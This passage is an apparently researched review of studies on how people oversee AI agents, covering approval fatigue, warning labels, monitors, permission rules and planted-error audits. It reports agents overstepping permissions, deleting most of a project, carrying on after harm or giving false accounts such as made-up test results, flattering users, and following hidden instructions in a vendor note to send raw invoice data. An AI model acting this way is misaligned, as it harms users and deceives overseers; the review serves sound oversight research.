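If certificates can reassure people too much, a warning label might make them more cautious. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested this with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI system, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. A control group saw no label. The other groups saw a notice that the system was AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the impact of sycophancy.

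The plain AI notice made no measurable difference. Both warnings about sycophancy slightly lowered people's opinions of the system. Moral trust fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the shorter warning and 0.16 with the longer one. Trust in the system's performance and its perceived objectivity each fell by 0.11 with either warning, below the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

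A difference of 0.11 is hard to see in practice. If you picked at random one person who had read the warning and one who had not, the first would trust the system's performance less than the second about 53% of the time. The warnings had even less effect on how much the AI's advice swayed people.

That gap between opinion and influence is to be expected when every answer carries the same warning, because the warning doesn't help people recognise which answers are flattery.

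People may also misjudge how much a label affects them. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants read paragraphs of advice under different disclaimer conditions and gave 378 sets of ratings. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and people generally found the advice credible whatever the disclaimer. Yet they rated the disclaimers' influence on them at an average of 3.25 out of 5. If an organisation asked its staff whether a warning had worked, they could easily say yes even if it had changed nothing.

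### What happens to systems without a label?

Labels can change how people judge unlabelled items. False news headlines without a warning seemed more credible when other headlines carried one, and labels on AI-generated images appear to have a similar side effect. CHI 2026 map, a website that reviews papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, describes a survey experiment with 1,354 participants. The labels reduced belief in false claims paired with AI-generated images, but they made people more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims paired with labelled AI images.

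The label correctly identified where each image came from, but people seem to have used it to judge whether the claim was true, which the label didn't cover.

A certificate should have the opposite side effect, making systems without one look worse. This could distort experiments in which the same people see both certified and uncertified systems. Suppose people rate an AI agent's trustworthiness at 3.2 when no agents have certificates. Once some do, people rate certified agents at 3.3 and the others at 2.9. The gap is 0.4, but only a quarter of it comes from greater trust in certified agents. Tausch and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each participant only one adviser, but their design can't show what happens in a workplace where people see some agents with a certificate and others without one.

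Suspicion of unbadged agents could aid vigilance. Suppose the employee has time for 100 checks a day, catches 80% of the errors in the requests she checks, and at first divides her checks equally between badged and unbadged agents. The badge then leads her to use all 100 on the unbadged ones.

| Error rate of badged agents | Error rate of unbadged agents | Errors caught with equal checks | Errors caught with all checks on unbadged agents |
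|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 1% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Moving checks from badged to unbadged agents helps when the badge is informative and does no harm at first when it is meaningless. It does harm when badged agents are worse, as websites with the TRUSTe seal were. Even with a good badge, the user would no longer notice if badged agents deteriorated. If the badge leads her to do 50 checks in total instead of 100, without adding any on unbadged agents, she catches fewer errors in every row.

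### Which of these experiments measured error detection?

None of the reported results shows how many of an AI system's errors people caught with and without a certificate. The bacteria experiment came closest, because participants received both right and wrong advice, but the available figures on reliance cover only the right advice. The FinBot experiment measured ratings and an imaginary investment, and participants could not inspect the adviser's work. Participants in the medical experiment only reported what they would do. The sycophancy experiment measured the AI's influence, but its labels were warnings rather than certificates. The image experiment measured belief in false claims, a kind of error detection, but those claims appeared beside the images and were not the work of a certified system.

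An experiment that filled this gap would need more people than most of these had. If people caught a planted error 60% of the time without a badge and 50% of the time with one, an experiment with one planted error per person would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The bacteria experiment had about 320 people with a certificate and 320 without, if the groups were equal.

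Planting ten errors per person would give more data from fewer people, but it would change what the experiment measures. Trainees on the simulated life-support system became more watchful after seeing the aid miss faults, and users of the bacteria system adjusted their trust with experience. After the first few errors, participants would respond more to the system's record than to its badge. The first error is therefore the most informative, and it matches the situation of an employee who has just started working with a verified agent and has not yet seen it fail.

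## How closely do people check the work of AI agents?

Several studies have measured how many of an AI agent's errors people catch. None of them used badges, but they show how much vigilance a badge could add or remove. A falsely reassuring badge could do serious damage if people would otherwise catch six errors in ten. It could hardly make things worse if they would catch only one in ten, and the bigger problem would then be getting people to check the work at all.

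### Feeling watchful, acting watchful and catching the fault

Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it. Some had done so on purpose, because the task was minor or they were in a hurry. One called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others noticed only when something went wrong, such as the AI citing an article that did not exist. Unlike people who skip checks deliberately, people who don't notice the lapse have no reason to resume checking when more is at stake.

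The experiment measured three kinds of oversight separately. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do to check, such as reading the code or running a test. *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix any fault. Each of the 36 participants had six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed those checks despite a hidden fault in the other two.

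People easily found the faults that made the checks fail, but they missed most of the hidden ones. After three tasks, they saw how well their solutions had performed, then completed three more. The table shows their progress on the hidden faults in each round.

| Stage reached | Before feedback (36 tasks) | After feedback (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the compulsory check | 33 | 32 |
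| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the fault | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the fault, including two fixed by other routes | 10 | 18 |

Almost everyone did some extra checking in both rounds, but the number of fixes nearly doubled after the feedback. Many of the failures to fix the fault began early in the checking, when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. The clearest improvement was in the later step of recognising the fault. Before the feedback, people overlooked the fault in four of the 15 tasks in which they had produced evidence of it, compared with one of 20 afterwards.

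Learning that they had failed may have made participants more alert. One recalled suspecting a trap in the questions after an unexpected failure. But everyone received feedback, so practice could also explain the gain. Participants' confidence barely changed, averaging 4.17 out of 5 on these tasks before the feedback and 4.09 after.

Skill at the task mattered more than familiarity with agents. Participants who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden faults, while those who rated themselves advanced fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The database employee may therefore catch more bad merges if she knows the customers well than if she has used many agents.

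### A clearer interface that made people surer

If people struggle to find the evidence, a better display of the agent's work should help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three studies of 12 people each. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent browses the web for a person and lists its steps beside screenshots.

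In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent answered wrongly in ten of the 12 completed attempts. Six times, it estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three of those six users noticed. Participants complained that the lists of steps were long and repetitive.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries accompanied different tasks, which may explain the gap. Still, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

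For the third study, the researchers built a new interface organized around the list of requirements, with each item linked to the relevant step or screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts below follow from the paper's averages.

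| Measure | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new interface, but only because people stopped rejecting correct answers. They caught the same number of errors as before. With the original interface, they were much less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the correct ones, so their doubt was a useful signal to look again. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both.

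Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green ticks beside the completed requirements contributed to the false confidence. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it. In this way, the ticks resemble a self-issued certification mark. One participant thought the system seemed "100% confident" because of them. But the ticks were introduced together with the links, highlights and summaries, and participants wrongly accepted only 11 answers with each interface, so the separate effect of the ticks remains unknown.

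### Approving without reading

Participants in these studies had minutes to examine each result. A person who supervises an agent at work may instead face a stream of small requests, most of them harmless. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. They are much more critical of the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them.

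A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the commands they approve. If fewer than 3% of an agent's commands are harmful, a supervisor could approve 97% of them and still stop every harmful one.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. If they rejected safe commands at the same rate that Claude Code users in general reject commands, about 3%, they were barely more likely to stop a dangerous command than a safe one by the end of a long session.

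The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason for the poor result, because testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early on. They may never have read the commands, or they may have read them without understanding them.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with its own automatic check. It does not report whether it randomised when each tester saw the dangerous command, so the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The testers were also working in a test environment, with no project of their own to protect, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

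People also approve actions that go beyond what they asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an assistant's 18 actions over a simulated day, under different permission systems. They explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped, according to a summary of the results in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Long-term fatigue is an unlikely explanation because there were so few actions to review.

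*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files. The reports cover 158 incidents of actual harm, along with demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused any. In 105 of the reports, failures of user review contributed to the problem. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking ("YOLO mode"), and in 31, the prompt had not made the effect of the command clear. Some reports involved both.

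People can read an approval prompt and still approve a harmful action if the prompt doesn't make clear what the action will do. "Run python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file may contain any instructions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command like this on a single line. Some approvals that look like careless mistakes caused by fatigue are therefore the result of unclear prompts.

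Zhong and colleagues describe a case much like the database employee's task. A user switched off delete protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Of the reports that mention recovery, 40% describe a loss that the user could not fully reverse.

Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that mention when they noticed it. That figure is probably too high, because people rarely report damage they haven't discovered. The reports also can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody counted the sessions in which it caused no harm.

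### Do experienced users check less, or differently?

People who have used an agent longer are more likely to let it run without approving its actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

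Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users stop approving every step and instead watch for moments when they need to step in. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical and concluded that experienced users give agents more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

The rise in interruptions may partly come from how Anthropic counts them. A new user who receives approval prompts can reject a bad command without interrupting the agent. An experienced user who has turned the prompts off can stop the same command only by interrupting. The experienced user then has a higher interruption rate, although both users caught one error. The rate also doesn't measure how many errors a user misses.

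The reasons for interrupting don't clearly show how closely people were checking either. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that people were following the work. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone. Long-term users may also differ from the people who gave up after ten sessions, so the figures don't necessarily show that individual users changed over time.

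*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Their comments on the code fell from an average of 1.01 per review in their earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of changes written by humans fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

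Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had merely gained justified trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. But a reviewer who correctly learns that an agent makes fewer mistakes has good reason to inspect less, by the same rule that determines when a check is worth the database employee's effort. Better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. The researchers did not measure the code's quality over time, and they acknowledge that the rise in approvals would be rational if the agents had improved.

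Whether automatic approval is sensible depends largely on what happens after a mistake. With the earlier costs, the database employee should check requests if more than 0.5% of them are wrong. If she can undo a bad merge for 10 dollars instead of losing 500, the threshold rises to 25%, and she can reasonably let the agent merge records without asking. Permanent deletions still need her approval. The lower cost applies only if someone notices the bad merge.

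Most agent actions may be reversible, like the merge, rather than irreversible, like the deletion. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, although it relied on Claude to classify them. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, who reported that their scrutiny depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of an action. If an employee approves 40 merges because she is tired, software that learns from users' approvals could wrongly infer that she prefers automatic merging.

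The evidence is consistent with some users sensibly changing how they check agents' work and others becoming complacent. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have "more honed instincts" for when to step in, but frequent users of agents in the coding experiment were no better at fixing hidden faults. An experiment that planted errors in agents' work for new and long-term users to check would give a clearer answer than counting their approvals.

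### What differs from a cockpit or a car?

Pilots and drivers also became less watchful when a machine worked well. But a pilot knows which dial shows the altitude, while someone supervising an agent may have to search a long record of plans, commands, web pages and messages for evidence of a mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce this material faster than anyone can meaningfully review it.

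An agent's work also varies much more than driving does. A driver who spends a month on the same motorway learns how the car handles it. An agent may fix a program in the morning and compare ticket prices in the afternoon, so 50 good results on one task are weak evidence of its error rate on the next. A badge or an overall reliability figure is equally weak evidence if it comes from tests on different work.

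A driver can see a car drift out of its lane, but a wrongly merged customer record looks like any other. The agent may not mention the problem either. Zhong and colleagues found that in 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction to harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as made-up test results.

Checking also takes a lot of effort. A driver can look at the road in a second, but confirming an agent's answer may require doing much of the task again. Several participants in the Magentic-UI experiment did this, and said they would not make the same effort in everyday life. When c, the effort of a check, approaches the effort of doing the work, people must choose between supervising badly and not using the agent.

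The person supervising an agent is usually also its user, who wants the task finished and decides what counts as finished. One participant asked Magentic-UI for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, noticed that it had found only five of six, and decided that five were "probably good enough". A researcher with an answer key would count this as a missed error, even though the user saw it and accepted it. Complacency is therefore harder to identify here than in a cockpit, where the pilot doesn't get to decide which altitude is correct.

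Some differences make the job easier. An agent can often wait for an answer, and a person can supervise before it starts and examine its work afterwards at her own pace. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits in advance, planned tasks with the agent, monitored it and reviewed the results. A study that counted only their reactions to prompts would miss much of their supervision.

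Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. Claude Code users examine plans more critically than single commands, but a user who approves a good plan still hasn't checked whether the agent followed it.

For these reasons, the numbers from cockpits and cars are a poor guide to how many of an agent's errors people will miss. The mechanisms are more likely to apply to agents. A visible failure seemed to make people more watchful in the coding experiment, as it did on the simulated life-support system. A run of successes also gives people supervising an agent the same reason to turn their attention to other things.

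### When software does the checking

People who check badly can have a program check for them. Claude Code's auto mode sends each command to a classifier that separates risky commands from safe ones. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw (89%), and it did equally well in short and long sessions.

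The testers stopped only six dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. If the classifier had already removed most of the prompts, people might do better because they would have more time for the rest, or worse if they assumed that it had dealt with every danger. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

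An 89% hit rate is impressive, but Anthropic does not report what share of safe commands the classifier blocked in the same experiment, which a complete comparison would need. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so subtler ones could be harder to catch.

This classifier examines what an agent is about to do. Software could also examine the trust marks on something the agent is about to use, such as a package of code from the internet. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether AI assistants do this without a dedicated checking step. The assistants received copies of six research software projects to install. Some copies carried one or more of these trust signals:

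- A digital signature, which can confirm who released the software.
- A signed record of how somebody built it.
- A list of its components.
- A statement of the project's official channels.

Some of the other copies had no added signals, some had a signature or build record from the wrong issuer, and some had contradictions in the project's own information. In just nine of 1,920 sessions with three AI models, the assistant opened a trust signal before deciding whether to install. The assistants never ran a command to verify one. They can't tell a forged signature from a valid one without that step, so the forgeries had no effect.

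Assistants had little to open in copies without signals, so comparing the two kinds of copy is less informative than the low rate on copies with signals. Shan also tried three of the most capable models available. They opened a signal before installing in one of 194 sessions, and again verified nothing. The most expensive of the three, Claude Fable 5, opened no signals in 50 sessions.

In half of the main sessions, the assistant had to ask for approval before each command. It opened a signal in three of those 960 sessions and in six of the 960 sessions without the requirement. A script granted all 4,498 requests, so this measured whether having to ask makes an assistant more careful, not whether a person would have refused. The assistants worked without internet access and from one fixed prompt in each setup. Newer models or an explicit instruction to verify signatures might have changed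 the result.

These assistants ignored the badge, so it could not make them complacent, mislead them or help them avoid a bad package. Publishing more trust signals won't change that. Shan concludes that developers have to build verification into the program that runs the model. Such a program could check the signature before every installation, without becoming less reliable over time, and refuse to continue if the signature didn't match the project's published key.

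Automatic verification would still show no more than the mark itself does. A valid signature shows that somebody with the right key released the package, not that the code is safe. An attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account and signing key could pass the check. If a program only looks for the word "verified" in an agent's listing, without checking with the issuer, any developer can pass by typing the word.

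Delegation also creates a new way for people to rely on a check that never happened. Suppose the database agent asks to install a package that helps it compare names, and mentions that the package is signed. The employee may assume that the agent has verified the signature, just as the students in the circuit-board experiment believed that the robot had inspected each board. If the agent then treats her approval as permission to proceed, it will install the package without either of them having checked the signature they relied on.

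## How should an oversight interface show an agent's status?

An approval prompt has little room, and its reader may spend only a few seconds on it. A badge takes up some of that room without showing what the request will do. A designer could use the space for information about the case at hand instead. Nobody has compared the two in an agent's prompts, but an experiment from November 2026 measured how useful such information is.

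### Four prompts for the same request

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. In the main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and the problem is visible only in the file's history.

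Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, six legitimate and six that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four prompts:

- **Description:** a short account of the action.
- **Details:** the description plus specifics such as the exact file and recipient.
- **Log:** the details plus the user's original instruction and everything the agent had done, in time order.
- **Consequence:** the same facts as the log, rearranged. The instruction came first, and a sentence above the buttons explained the combined effect, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". People could open the log entries behind it.

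In the table, sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) follow from the pooled counts.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

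People with more information objected more readily, so they turned down more legitimate requests. But they also became better at telling legitimate requests from illegitimate ones.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Rearranging those facts around the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by a further 8.3 percentage points, or 7.9 after statistical adjustment. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the final design may be no better than a plain log at preventing unsafe approvals, though it was probably about five seconds faster. It did not help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt.

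The extra information takes time to read and causes needless stops. Suppose the database employee receives 1,000 requests, 20 of them wrong, and the rates in the table apply. She would stop about six more wrong requests with the consequence prompt than with the description, which saves about 3,100 dollars at 500 dollars each. She would also stop 57 more sound requests and spend an extra 4.7 hours reading. If her time costs 40 dollars an hour, the consequence prompt is worthwhile as long as a needless stop costs less than about 50 dollars.

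The benefit in practice could be smaller, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe and people tend to miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Only 20 unpaid volunteers saw each prompt, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis.

People could also come to trust the consequence sentence too much. The experiment assumed that the sentence was correct, but in practice it would come from monitoring software. In a separate test, the researchers' own monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases. They recommend linking every claim to evidence and clearly marking any gaps, but they have not tested whether people notice when the sentence is wrong.

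The same monitor can block actions without human approval. For one agent, this cut the runs in which it did something forbidden from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the harmless tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest asking people only when the monitor lacks the evidence to decide.

### A pass mark, a grade or a count?

Grades can separate agents that would all earn the same pass mark, but the certifier has to choose the boundaries between grades. No boundary between an A and a B suits every job, because the employee's threshold for checking is 0.5% when a bad merge costs 500 dollars and 25% when she can undo it for 10 dollars.

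A count, such as "3 of 600 test merges were wrong", lets a reviewer compare the agent's error rate with the threshold for the job she is doing. It also shows how large the test was, and so how uncertain the rate is, which a grade such as "A" would hide. Three errors in 600 is a rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%. If her threshold falls within that range, this test can't settle whether she should check the agent's merges.

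Counts are harder to use than grades, especially for someone who doesn't know her threshold. Her company could compare the counts with a threshold for her and display the result as an instruction, such as "Open every pair". The evidence for counts comes from simulated drones and combat tasks, where people used a predictive value or an overall reliability figure well. Nobody has tested counts against grades in an agent's approval prompt.

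### What did the check cover?

People often treat a narrow check as a general assurance, as many did with the web padlock. Users of an AI tool that checked other AI systems did the same.

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that sent each chatbot reply to a second AI model, by default one from a different company. The second model checked for 14 kinds of problem, including overconfidence, flattery and possible fabrication. A label under the reply showed either the number of issues or "No issues detected". The labels were hidden for the first week and visible for the second.

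Some participants took "No issues detected" as confirmation that a reply was accurate or safe. One wrote that it "makes me trust the information more". The message meant only that the second model had found none of the listed problems. On 100 test conversations, that model agreed with the researchers' labels about whether there was any issue 75% of the time. An independent human annotator agreed 71% of the time, so the disagreement is partly due to the difficulty of the task.

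The warnings raised awareness more clearly than they changed behaviour. Of the 45 participants, 44 agreed the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. After a flagged reply, they asked for a source, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot 10.8% of the time when they could see the flag and 8.7% when they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They also reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often in the second week. One participant later said that they sometimes don't think to check when using chatbots without the tool.

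The hidden week always came first, so people's chatbot tasks may have changed between the two weeks. The logs also didn't record any checking done outside the chatbot. The study therefore can't establish that the tool reduced checking, but it gives designers a reason to follow Elangovan and colleagues' advice to show an auditor's scope and fallibility.

An agent's badge could state what was tested, on which version and when, and which conditions were not tested. But that adds several lines of text that are the same on every request, and the employee will soon stop reading them. The interface could instead compare the audit with the current job and show only the mismatches, such as "The audit covered individual customers. 61 of these pairs are businesses." This gives the employee a reason to open particular records. The interface could also withdraw the badge when the developer changes the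 model. No experiment has tested either idea with people supervising agents.

### When should the status appear?

A badge is most useful while the employee is choosing an agent, because some of her options have it and others don't. In the experiment with simulated good and bad AI systems, accuracy scores helped people choose better systems. Once she has chosen, the badge looks the same on every request, so the best place for it is the catalogue of agents. The approval prompt need only mention it if something has changed, but should link to the catalogue because a colleague who inherits the agent would never see it otherwise. No experiment has compared the two placements, so this recommendation rests on reasoning about what a fixed display can do.

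Companies might also want to let users set permission rules in advance. Zhong and colleagues point out that people who switch off approval prompts might face hundreds of them in a session if they left them on. With rules in place, users would get fewer prompts and might give each one more thought.

In August 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this idea on 113 people in the US who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

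One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that overstepped, to the user. A third group wrote its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Measure | Approve every action | AI review | Own rules |
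|---|---|---|---|
| Overstepping actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people who used their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between people's own rules and AI review was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

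The rules blocked so little mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overstepping actions the assistant asked about. People who were asked to approve each action allowed only 40% of the same seven actions. Some of that gap arises because people who chose "never" for an action weren't asked about it, so those who were asked were a more permissive group. But this can't explain why the rules blocked so little overall, because the figures for blocked actions include those that "never" rules stopped. The trial did not establish why people with rules were more permissive. Writing the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

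Private information is the clearest example. A "never" rule would have stopped both actions in that category that overstepped, without blocking anything the tasks required. Yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read their private messages. Choosing "ask" was understandable, because they couldn't know in advance what "never" would block.

The trial has some weaknesses. More than half of the people in the rules group joined after random assignment had ended, although the gap was 25 points among those assigned at random. The researcher also defined overstepping by the assigned task, so it included actions that users may have wanted, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most people in every group approved. The trial involved no real money or messages.

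Participants felt equally in control under all three systems, so asking employees whether they feel in control is a poor way to choose between permission systems. For the database agent, a rule such as "never delete records permanently" would settle a decision in advance, while a rule to ask about every merge would still leave a person to decide each time.

### Judging before seeing the status

An interface can hide a machine's advice until the person has made their own judgement. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts people before they accept something without thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

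*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that forcing people to think about an AI's advice reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but that people often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. That is a serious problem for an approval prompt, because people can often switch it off.

Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing has reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. The methods failed especially with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A forced pause gives these people time to check the recommendation but doesn't give them more reason to.

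*AI Watchdog* also reports five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. Placing two customer records side by side may therefore help more than making the employee wait before she can click.

Delayed display suits confidence scores and warnings better than certification badges. The employee can judge a pair of records before she sees the agent's confidence in that pair, but she can't forget a badge she saw yesterday. At 30 seconds a pair, judging 400 pairs this way would take more than three hours, so a company would have to limit the method to a sample. These experiments were about advice, not badges on agents, so the benefit for agent supervision is a guess.

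### Random audits and planted errors

When an agent rarely makes errors, its supervisor is more likely to miss the ones it does make, because people are worse at finding things that are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one and looked at fewer objects in each image.

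Airports deal with this by having the X-ray system insert a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Screeners get feedback on their performance, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are so rare. The airport also records how many of the inserted images each screener finds. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

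Screeners at one European airport found 88% of the fake threats that a system had added to their screening images, but some of the threats were easy to recognise as fakes. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that in 34% the threat looked wrongly placed or the scenario was unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to a bag. Screeners who learn to spot fakes could score well and still miss real weapons.

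Planted threats might also make screeners better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, recount that detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not. But performance data on the system are classified, so outsiders can't easily determine which features helped. The researchers therefore ran laboratory experiments in which students searched a display of similar shapes for a rare letter.

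In the last experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. The researchers then added trials that always contained a target, and 80% of these had the same letter. Detection of that letter in the ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the added trials.

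Eye tracking suggests a reason. With planted trials, students looked first at items that resembled the letter planted most often, but they did not look at more items before giving up. A company that planted only merges of customers who share a name might therefore train its employee to look only for shared names. Training on simulated life support similarly helped only with the kind of failure the trainees had already met.

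Planted trials improved detection even without feedback. Students who received feedback were more accurate overall (75.1% compared with 68.0%), but their advantage was not reliably larger in the session with planted trials. The two groups may therefore have differed for reasons other than feedback. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because it makes people notice the planted targets they missed.

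The planted trials made up a quarter of the session and outnumbered the real targets. Planting them at that rate at work would be expensive. If the employee checks 100 real requests a week, she would also have to check about 33 planted ones, which would take about 66 dollars of her time. If 2% of the real requests are wrong and her detection rate rises by the same 8.4 percentage points, she would prevent about 84 dollars of extra losses a week, only 18 dollars more than the cost. At an error rate of 0.5%, she would prevent only about 21 dollars of losses.

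A handful of planted errors can still be worthwhile as a measure of how many errors she misses. Together with random audits, they let the company estimate how often the agent is wrong:

estimated error rate = share of random checks in which she finds an error ÷ share of planted errors she catches.

If a reviewer finds errors in 1% of randomly chosen requests and catches half the planted errors, the agent's true error rate is about 2%. The estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. The interface also has to discard any planted merge she approves before it reaches the database. Nobody has tested whether regularly planting errors makes people who supervise agents more vigilant.

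### What does the EU AI Act ask for?

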